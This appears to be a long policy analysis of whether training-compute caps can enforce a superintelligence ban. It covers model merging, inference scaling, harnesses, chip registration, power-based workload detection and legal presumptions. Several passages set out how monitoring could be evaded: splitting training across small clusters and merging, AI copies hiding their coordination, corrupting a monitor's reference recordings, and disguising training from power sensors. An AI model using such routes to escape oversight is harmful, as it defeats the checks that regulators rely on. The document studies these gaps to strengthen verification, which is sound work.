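The simplest way to merge two models is to average their parameters one by one. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model. For models with 70 billion parameters, this takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which a laptop can do in seconds if it has enough memory.

Averaging weights usually works only for models fine-tuned from the same base. Two models trained separately may learn similar skills but store them in different places, so averaging tends to destroy the skills of both.

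In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers many times with different settings, then averaged the weights of the models that worked well together. In their main experiments, the merged model was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model and took no more compute to run.

Merging can improve performance more when the models have different skills. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues combined a Japanese language model with two mathematics models that shared its base. The original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30% on mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best merged model scored 55.2%. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Prateek Yadav and colleagues found that merging eight large specialist models often gave better results on unfamiliar tasks than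 training one model on all the specialists' data.

These gains are useful, but they come mostly from combining skills the original models already had. There is little evidence that merging could produce a model far better than the best existing ones.

### Counting a merged model

Suppose two developers start with the same base model, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and each adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP of further training. Each model then has a total of 6.5 × 10^23. If someone merges them, counting the base model once gives 7 × 10^23, which is under a 10^24 cap. Adding the two totals counts the base model twice and gives 1.3 × 10^24, which is over the cap.

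Counting the base model's training compute once is clearly better than counting it again for each model in the merge, since the base was trained only once. A cap has to specify one method or the other, because nearly all models that merge well share a base. Aguirre's definition gives the lower figure, because it adds up a set of computations and each one can appear in the set only once.

Counting the base once still limits repeated merging. A developer could merge eight such branches and reach exactly 10^24, but a ninth would exceed the cap. Given what Yadav and colleagues found, counting each branch in full seems reasonable.

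The MIRI draft doesn't clearly cover merging. It defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Plain averaging changes the parameters without any search or learning, and the person doing it doesn't have to check whether the result is better. But a court could call the methods in the two earlier studies optimisation. Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best way to combine their models, and Wortsman and colleagues kept a model in the average only if it improved the score on test data.

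Classifying a merge as a training run would achieve little by itself, because the draft limits the operations in each run and a merge involves so few that it would always be legal. To cover merging, the draft would have to count the compute of the parent models toward the merged model's total, with shared ancestors counted once.

The gap could also help someone avoid monitoring. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed can do 5 × 10^22 FLOP in about three months. Eight people with separate clusters could each train one branch, then average the results into a model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP of additional training. Each run would need approval because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP, but none would use a cluster that inspectors routinely watch.

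Broader wording would help cover merged models. The American bill's pause would forbid anyone from modifying a system above its threshold, and averaging two such systems would presumably count as modification. SB 1047 covered copies of a large model "subjected to post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", which also fits merging fairly well. Neither phrase fits distillation, because a student is a new model rather than a modified copy of its teacher.

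### Descendants of open models

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download, fine-tune, merge or distil it. No official register records the resulting models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets uploaders name the base model and say whether they fine-tuned or merged it, but this relies on their honesty. Many of the resulting models never appear on a public site.

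Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent "large modifications" to open models over the cap. The s1 experiment suggests that small modifications can matter too, at least in mathematics. This may be tolerable while the available teacher models are no more capable than those of 2025, but it would be much less so if someone published a far stronger model before the agreement took effect.

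A signed record of each model's ancestors would give honest developers the figures they need to calculate their own compute totals. A dishonest developer could claim to have trained a merged model from scratch, but officials might disprove this by comparing its parameters with those of known models. They would find it harder to detect undisclosed distillation, because a student model's parameters need not resemble its teacher's.

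The simplest liability rule would blame the person whose work took a descendant model's total compute over the cap. In a merge, that would be whoever averaged the models, perhaps a hobbyist who did not know how much compute the parents had used.

SB 1047 would have put more responsibility on the original developer by requiring it to take reasonable care that derivatives of a covered model did not pose unreasonable risks. If someone else fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result would have become a covered model in its own right. Such a duty gives the original developer a reason to be careful before publishing a model, but also makes it answerable for changes it can't see or undo.

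For AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, Aguirre goes further and proposes strict, joint and several liability for harm done by "the model or its outputs/actions". Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any responsible party, so victims would usually pursue the richest one. For a model derived from an open model, that would often be the company that published the original, so some companies would probably stop publishing models.

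The word "outputs" could even make a teacher model's developer liable for harm caused by a student model. That might be fair if the developer sold its model's answers as training data. It would be much harder to justify if the student's developer had obtained the answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, so such a law would need an exception for companies that took reasonable steps to prevent copying.

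## Capability gained without more training

Distillation and merging produce new models, which officials can at least try to count. Developers can also get more capability from an existing model without changing its parameters, by letting it reason for longer, running many copies of it, or giving it better tools and software. None of this adds to the model's training compute, so a training cap doesn't limit it.

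### Running a model for longer

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes three ways to use more computation on a question. In parallel scaling, the model answers the question many times and a program picks the best or most common answer. In sequential scaling, the model revises one answer step by step. In internal scaling, the model reasons for longer on harder questions, as OpenAI's o1 does.

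Parallel scaling is the easiest to analyse. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one success 87% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program, but it can't quickly check a business plan. And if the model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts don't help.

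*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that gained a great deal from extra computation. When its trained network chose moves directly, it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of the best human players. When a search program ran the same network thousands of times per move, the rating rose to 5,185, enough to win practically every game against the network alone. But Go suits this kind of search unusually well because it has exact rules and a clear winner.

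For language models, Ord cites a 2023 estimate that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute. The estimate implies that this much extra inference would match a model trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. To cancel a thousandfold gain, officials would have to lower a cap from 10^24 FLOP to 10^21, which a gaming computer could reach in about a year.

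Ord adds that performance often levels off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. Developers are raising that limit, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the generous end of the same 2023 estimate, under which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Even then, inference has the same diminishing returns as training, so each further improvement requires a much larger increase in compute.

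*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) mathematically models an AI system that produces several candidate answers, which a second system scores. In this model, extra inference is more useful than extra training if the scoring is accurate and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. This is mildly reassuring for a ban on superintelligence, since the research needed to build superintelligence is presumably hard to do and hard to score. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which smaller models with well-allocated inference outperformed larger ones on difficult reasoning problems.

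Extra inference limits how widely a model can be used. If a model needs 100 times more computation per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. That would slow the model's effect on the economy but would hardly hinder someone who wanted a few answers about making a biological weapon. Ord suggests that people might use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a small number of important tasks.

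Developers under a training cap could also design models to use less compute per answer. If a developer halves the number of parameters and doubles the training data, the training compute stays the same but each answer takes half as much compute. The developer can then run twice as many attempts with the same compute.

### What a larger budget bought in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none.

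Epoch AI also tested the same version of Astra again with larger budgets and different software setups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems, but the total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official test. The solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have cut off all of them. Astra solved two of those problems in only one of three attempts. On most of the remaining problems, it failed in all 172 attempts.

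The three extra solutions show that testing a model on a fixed budget can understate its ability. They don't show how fast ability grows with spending, because Epoch AI changed the budget and the software at the same time. Epoch AI doesn't count the five solutions as a benchmark score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. In September, Epoch AI had complained that companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results, including how much inference they used. Without those figures, officials can't tell whether a new result came from better training or more inference.

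### Software around a model

A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. OpenAI tested how changing the harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn.

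OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning of the model Sol and summarised text that would otherwise have been deleted. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found an even larger difference with a newer model.

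ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, was 62.7%, at the highest reasoning setting. With an adapter that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 98.6% at the same setting and its best score, 99.9%, at a lower one. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter, so better memory made up for nearly all the lost reasoning.

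The better harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was more than three times as fast. A regulator who looked only at computation would have found the more capable setup less worrying.

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so some of this improvement came from removing a handicap. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because that harness treats every company's model alike. But a safety regulator needs to know what a model can do with the best software its users could give it, because a test with a poor harness could make a dangerous model look safe.

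Besides preserving memory, software can help a model improve its solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops", in which a program asks a model to solve a task, then repeatedly tests the solution, returns the result to the model and asks for a better version. In another harness, Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

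Officials who inspect training runs would not see a new harness, because writing one requires no training. The MIRI draft defines the methods used to create frontier models, and it explicitly excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The draft also restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI". That restriction might cover a harness, but officials would then have to police ordinary software.

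### Many copies at once

When a training run ends, its chips are free to run the finished model. Ord cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimates that these chips could run "millions" of copies. One copy can divide a project into parts, assign them to other copies, and combine the results. The harness in Epoch AI's Erdős test already let models delegate work to subagents.

Running many copies of a model is most useful for work that divides easily. A thousand copies could search a thousand programs for security flaws in the time one copy takes to search one. They would help less with a problem whose steps must be done in order, or one that needs an idea no copy is likely to produce.

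A large team of model copies can run on a small cluster of chips. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, or 7 × 10^12 per second at 50 tokens per second. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could run about 230 such copies at 10% of their rated speed.

### Aguirre's limit on the rate of computation

Aguirre proposes an inference limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. He would measure a system's rate by dividing the computation used to produce an output by the time since the previous output. The limit would apply to an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)", so copies that work together would count as one system.

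To enforce a compute cap, Aguirre would require special controls on fast, connected clusters that can perform at least 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s. The chips would report their use to a remote "governor" and need its regular permission to keep running. They could also enforce a speed limit directly or block connections to chips not on an approved list.

In one passage, Aguirre applies his other limit, 10^27 FLOP, to all the computation behind an output, including inference. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would then have 10^26 FLOP left for any one task and would use it up in about 12 days at the maximum rate. Elsewhere he applies the limit only to training, which would let the model work on the task indefinitely.

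The table applies the broader version of the total limit and leaves out training compute, to show what inference alone would use.

| What someone does | Over the rate limit? | Time to reach the total limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one system at 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second | Yes | 58 days |
| Links ten systems that each run at 2 × 10^19 | Yes, if officials find the links | 58 days |
| Runs the same ten systems on unrelated tasks | No | 1.6 years each |
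| Gives a 70-billion-parameter model 10,000 times its usual inference on one question | No | Never |
| Gives a model a better harness | Not as a result of the change | No sooner |

A single system that used a huge data centre to do years of work in days would exceed the rate limit. But Ord's example of a small model with 10,000 times more inference would fall far below it. If an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens, Ord's example would take about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed could do in four hours. A limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent most ordinary use of AI.

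The limit would also allow a huge number of copies of a model to work together. At 50 tokens a second each, 10^20 FLOP per second is enough for about 14 million copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, or a million copies of one that uses a trillion parameters for each token.

Larger teams of AI copies could try to hide the connections between their parts. Training a model across many chips requires very fast links, but copies can cooperate by exchanging text. If 10,000 copies each sent 50 tokens a second, their combined traffic would be about 16 megabits a second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. The MIRI draft would treat chips as one cluster if people networked them "to perform workloads together", however slow the link. This definition would cover the copies, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to discover what the copies were sending each other.

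A cap on computing speed could also prohibit ordinary use. Aguirre suggests estimating a system's rate from the total speed of the cluster that runs it. The largest known data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, can run at about 15 times his limit, so it would count as over the limit even if it handled only short, unrelated conversations. Officials could exempt such conversations, but a developer might then describe a coordinated team of AI instances as serving separate customers.

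Ord recommends changing how officials test models instead of relying on computation alone. They could assess a model's abilities assuming that users will have a large inference budget, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly does. He also suggests a second, lower training threshold for models that developers have prepared to use a lot of inference. Neither change would stop someone from putting better software around an existing model.

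### MIRI's premise

Because the MIRI draft restricts training rather than use, Scher and colleagues say it works only if governments "stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". They say governments would also have to control inference once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could substantially automate AI development, because a model that automates development could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

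Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. Inspectors would presumably have to know which model was running and what its users were asking it to do. They might also have to monitor clusters of 16 H100s or fewer.

A model that is harmless when an agreement begins might become dangerous two years later, without further training, because someone has written a better harness for it. Scher and colleagues write that an innovation that made much better use of inference would pose a major risk to their proposed agreement and might come with little warning. In 2025 they already saw reasoning models as an early sign of such a change.

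### Whether the models of 2026 are already too dangerous

Some evidence suggests that governments have already missed the moment. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model leads in cybersecurity and scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Astra has also solved mathematical problems that were open until August. On ARC-AGI-3, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Anthropic claims that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, which bears directly on MIRI's second condition, though people still supervise that work.

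Other results show large gaps in Astra's abilities. It solved only 3% of the Erdős problems on the fixed budget, and most remained unsolved even with much higher spending. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems. The cybersecurity results come from OpenAI itself, and a perfect benchmark score doesn't establish that a model could cause a catastrophe.

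These results make it harder to assume that the best existing models are safe to run without restrictions, especially for hacking and AI research. The harness results also make a low test score less reassuring, since the same model might do far better with different software. None of the results show that a superintelligence exists or that anyone could assemble one from current models.

A government that adopted the MIRI draft now would therefore have good reason to add inference controls for the most capable models. These controls are practical for now with closed models such as Astra, because their developers keep the parameters private. Officials could require the developers to limit certain uses, record others and keep the parameters secure. If someone stole or published the parameters, officials would have to look for the model on every cluster that could run it.

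## Checking that the limit is kept

To enforce a compute cap, inspectors have to know where the AI chips are, whether those chips are training models or running them, and how many operations each training run uses. Even inspectors who could count operations perfectly would miss a training run in an undeclared data centre.

### Finding and tracking chips

Each country that joined the MIRI agreement would have 120 days to find every cluster within its borders that has more capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The country would also send the coalition's technical body a register of the chips in these clusters, with their locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days.

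The largest clusters are easy to find. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as the biggest data centres, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts and fit in two servers. To find clusters that small, officials would have to rely on sales records, interviews, informers and sting operations.

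Sales records can also miss smuggled chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours.

The plan is to register the biggest clusters first, because they could break the cap fastest. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed.

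| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Clusters slightly smaller than 1,000 chips might not appear on the register until day 100. By then, a developer with 900 chips could have performed nearly 8 × 10^24 operations. The two-year target for the smallest clusters also conflicts with the treaty text, which allows 120 days for all of them.

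New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Two or three firms dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes most of the processors. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's chip industry would need the same monitoring.

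Before moving chips, owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so a company could not report good chips as scrap and keep them.

### The 16-chip rule

The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. MIRI's *Summary* describes the limit, 16 H100s, as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. A lab with a few more might have to move its chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners.

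At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 operations a day

They would pass 10^22, the level at which a run needs approval, in about 18 days, and 10^24 in about five years. With 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, as in the table, these times fall to about a week and two years, so inspectors should plan for the shorter times.

Under the rule, a developer would therefore need a long time to break the cap on an unmonitored cluster, but could easily use one to exceed 10^22 FLOP without asking for approval. Spreading training across many small clusters would weaken any monitoring system that relies on finding large ones.

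### Approval and inspection on site

For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government would send the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the operations needed. The run would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could look at the data only under supervision and could not take storage devices away. The developer could make small changes during training if the technical body had approved them in advance.

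Companies would worry about their trade secrets because the technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments. An American developer could reasonably fear that a Chinese competitor would learn how it prepared its data.

The inspectors would also have many runs to check. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, which implies that a run of 10^22 costs about $10,000. Many universities and small companies could afford one, and each run would need inspectors from two governments.

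If a country suspected that another was hiding chips, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the coalition agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model, avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, a country whose request failed would have to rely on its intelligence agencies. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where the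 two governments may trust each other least.

### The British register

Under ControlAI's draft, a British official would start with a designated provider's register of its customers. Suppose an entry shows that a customer had 1,000 H100s for a year to do drug research. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could have performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 12 times MIRI's cap, but the entry would not show whether any of those operations were for training.

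This matters less in Britain than it would under a cap, because the British offence does not depend on an operation count. But the register has another gap, because a provider has to list the people to whom it makes compute available, and a developer that used only its own chips would arguably have nobody to list. The developer would still have to report its total capacity if the Home Secretary designated it as a provider.

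British inspectors would have stronger powers of entry than MIRI's. The Home Secretary could send them to a designated provider without suspecting an offence, and to other business premises on reasonable suspicion, but they could not enter a private home. They could test a company's AI system without letting the company record the tests, which would make it harder for the company to train the system to pass later ones.

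### Telling training from inference

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what they are calculating. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep logs of their activity for inspectors to analyse later. Inspectors would have to trust hardware that the operator controls to rely on those logs. Researchers have therefore begun testing sensors that measure a chip's electricity use from outside.

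In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single chip and made 1,610 recordings while it ran 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI program. Their software identified training with 97% accuracy on families of models it had not seen, but it did worse on some kinds of disguised training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. It compares a GPU's supply current with earlier recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, if an operator corrupts the earlier recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training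 without any sign that it has failed.

The single false alarm is too little evidence to estimate a reliable rate. But if it were typical, a data centre with a separate monitor on each of 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals.

A power meter on the whole building would be simpler. During a large training run, the chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find this cycle even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

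They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. Even against the most effective one, they caught at least 87% of runs over a day of monitoring. In small-scale training, that method also raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%. These results are promising, but they come from a model of a data centre rather than measurements of a real one. Other computing jobs with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms.

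An alarm means only that the chips are probably training something. The MIRI draft allows small training runs, so an inspector also has to know how many operations the chips performed.

### Counting the operations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check a developer's count of the compute it has used. The developer declares the jobs it ran, and inspectors rerun parts of them on computers they trust and check whether the results match. They then compare the compute those jobs should have used with an estimate of the data centre's total, based on measurements such as power use. If the declared jobs account for too little of that total, this would suggest that the developer had left something out.

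This comparison has to be extremely accurate to enforce a low cap. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed performs about 1.25 × 10^26 operations a year. A 1% error could hide 1.25 × 10^24 operations, which is over MIRI's cap. The same data centre could not reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations within a year, even if all its computation were hidden.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for uses of compute that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times MIRI's cap. The researchers warn that smaller violations may be hard to distinguish from measurement error, and that checking small-scale use would require more precise and more intrusive methods.

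### What works now

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that an operator who evaded one would still have to evade the others. The layers that depend on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Governments could set these up with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal employees.

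The technical layers are security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around all of these until researchers make substantial progress. Inspectors could add sensors to existing chips, but would also need tamper-proof enclosures and separate trusted computers. The strongest versions of the interception devices need redesigned hardware, and insecure chips may need to be replaced.

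Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think installing them on existing chips could take another one to two years. Relying on newly made chips instead might take about four years.

Until then, inspectors would have to use cruder methods. With the training methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could replace the cables with slower ones. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Switching chips off works with current technology, but the more often inspectors required it, the less people would benefit from the existing models that the agreement lets them keep.

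### Smaller clusters each year

As algorithms improve, the 16-chip limit has to fall along with the cap. MIRI's plan allows two years to finish registering clusters above 16 chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, officials would by then need to start looking for clusters a ninth of that size.

Those smaller clusters would be more numerous as well as harder to find. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number of clusters larger than s is proportional to

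1 ÷ s^a

If a were 1, the number of clusters inspectors had to watch would triple each time the size limit was cut to a third. After two cuts there would be nine times as many, and some would be in small offices and private homes, where monitoring is much more intrusive.

More training runs would also need approval. If the 10^22 threshold fell at the same rate, after two years a run costing about $1,100 at 2025 prices would need both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

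## Whether staying under the limit is a legal defence

If inspectors confirm that a training run stayed under the cap, but tests then show that the model can do things the ban was meant to prevent, the developer will cite the inspectors' figures in its defence. Whether those figures help in court depends on how the law connects the cap to the separate offence of creating superintelligence.

Legislators could make compliance a safe harbour, so that no court could convict a developer of the outcome offence if it had stayed under the cap, whatever its model turned out to do. Or they could create a rebuttable presumption of innocence, under which a court would assume that a developer under the cap was innocent of the offence unless someone brought evidence of guilt. The presumption would add little in a criminal trial, because prosecutors have to prove guilt anyway. It would matter more in civil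 lawsuits, and when an official wants a search warrant or an order to suspend work.

Legislators also have to decide whether exceeding the cap, which would normally be an offence in itself, should count as evidence of the more serious offence of trying to build superintelligence. Under a rebuttable presumption of guilt, a court would assume that the developer was trying to do so unless the developer produced evidence to the contrary. If a breach were conclusive proof, the court would have to convict the developer of the more serious offence whatever evidence it produced.

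Two examples show how much it matters whether staying under a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a legal defence. A research model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP is under the cap, but tests show it can break into computer networks and do AI research without human help. A driving model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is over the cap, but it can only drive.

| Legal effect | Research model, under the cap | Driving model, over the cap |
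|---|---|---|
| Compliance is a safe harbour | No conviction for the outcome offence | No effect |
| Compliance creates a presumption of innocence | Conviction possible if the test results prove the offence | No effect |
| Breach creates a presumption of guilt | No effect | No conviction if the developer shows that the model can only drive |
| Breach is conclusive proof | No effect | Conviction for trying to build superintelligence |

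A legislature can choose one rule for staying under the cap and another for exceeding it. It can also give the cap no special effect on the outcome offence, so that courts treat the amount of compute like any other evidence.

### MIRI's assumption about aims

Article II(2)(a) of the draft by Scher and colleagues provides that AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV and the coalition's technical body has not explicitly authorised it. The assumption would therefore not apply to a carmaker that had obtained an exception for its driving model. For a carmaker without one, the clause mentions no evidence that could rebut the assumption, so read literally, it makes a breach conclusive proof of that aim.

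The draft makes this assumption for a practical reason. Its working definition of superintelligence is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no government could easily prove that a foreign laboratory was trying to build one. The assumption lets the coalition respond to an oversized run without first settling an argument about motives. The draft also provides for dispute resolution, meant to prevent unnecessary "Protective Actions" against a country. A government could presumably explain in that process that its carmaker had made a mistake.

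The draft also has a procedure for accidents. A government that discovers an oversized run on its territory must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. That approval might count as authorisation for the rest of the run.

The "limits" that trigger the assumption certainly include the caps on training and post-training, but it is less clear whether they include Article IV's requirement of approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. If they do, a university that spent about $20,000 on a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP without seeking approval would be assumed to be pursuing superintelligence.

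Developers that stay under the limit get no matching assumption in their favour. Article I commits governments not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", whatever their size. The technical body can also pause a run or a class of runs, so it could stop the research model halfway through training even though its developer had respected every limit. But this power covers training runs, so it would not clearly apply to the model once training had ended.

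### Precautions in the British draft

ControlAI's draft has no compute figure, so the presumptions that go with its offence of intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence attach to other things.

Under section 7(3), a developer charged with the intentional offence could not defend itself by showing that it hoped to produce benefits, that the work was a sideline to other research, or that it followed a voluntary code. A company also could not rely on a compute ceiling it had set for itself. The exclusion of voluntary arrangements covers only those "not required by or under an enactment", so it would not apply to a cap that Parliament had made law. But a statutory cap would still be a weak defence, because someone can intend to build superintelligence and stay under it.

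To prove recklessness, prosecutors have to show that the developer's activities created a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. They also have to show that the developer gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have done so. Section 8 makes both easier to prove:

- Under section 8(2), a court presumes a substantial risk if the developer's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking, or is materially connected with one.
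- Under section 8(3), breaking the precautions that the Home Secretary has prescribed is enough to establish the developer's failure to deal properly with the risk, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The breach must have happened at the time of the alleged offence and have a material connection to the risk.

Suppose a company's new model is much better at breaking into networks, and the company skipped the training data filtering that the regulations required. If skipping it contributed to the risk, prosecutors could prove the company was reckless without direct evidence of what its managers were thinking.

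Using only 5 × 10^23 FLOP would not help the developer of the research model, because the improvement in hacking alone would trigger section 8(2). The driving model would trigger neither presumption.

Compute could still matter under section 13(3), which lets the Home Secretary prescribe "evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators" as evidence of a material improvement. The Home Secretary might try to prescribe a training-compute threshold. But under the section such evidence is not conclusive, so a company that exceeded the threshold could challenge it with test results. Staying below the threshold would not guarantee a finding of no material improvement either.

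Section 8(4) requires courts to consider any further precautions the developer took, how foreseeable the risk was, and whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. A voluntary compute ceiling might help the developer here, since section 7(3) applies only to the intentional offence. Precautions count only if their purpose was to prevent superintelligence. A decision to train a smaller model might qualify, but an off switch for a finished superintelligence would not.

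Employees have a separate defence in section 22(2). They must show they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer whose managers gave her false test results might succeed, but one who saw the real results probably would not, even if every training run was small.

### Two court cases on presumptions

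Presumptions of guilt conflict with the principle that prosecutors must prove their case. European and American courts both allow some presumptions, but American courts are stricter.

The leading European case is *Salabiaku v France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport in 1979 to collect what he said he expected to be a parcel of African food. He took a padlocked trunk with no name on it through customs, and officers found 10 kilograms of cannabis inside. An appeal court acquitted him of illegally importing drugs, giving him the benefit of the doubt. But it upheld his fine for smuggling, because French customs law made anyone in possession of smuggled goods responsible for them.

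The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the presumption of innocence. It held that countries may use presumptions in criminal law if they keep them "within reasonable limits" that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had examined the evidence and could still have acquitted Salabiaku if circumstances beyond his control explained his possession of the trunk.

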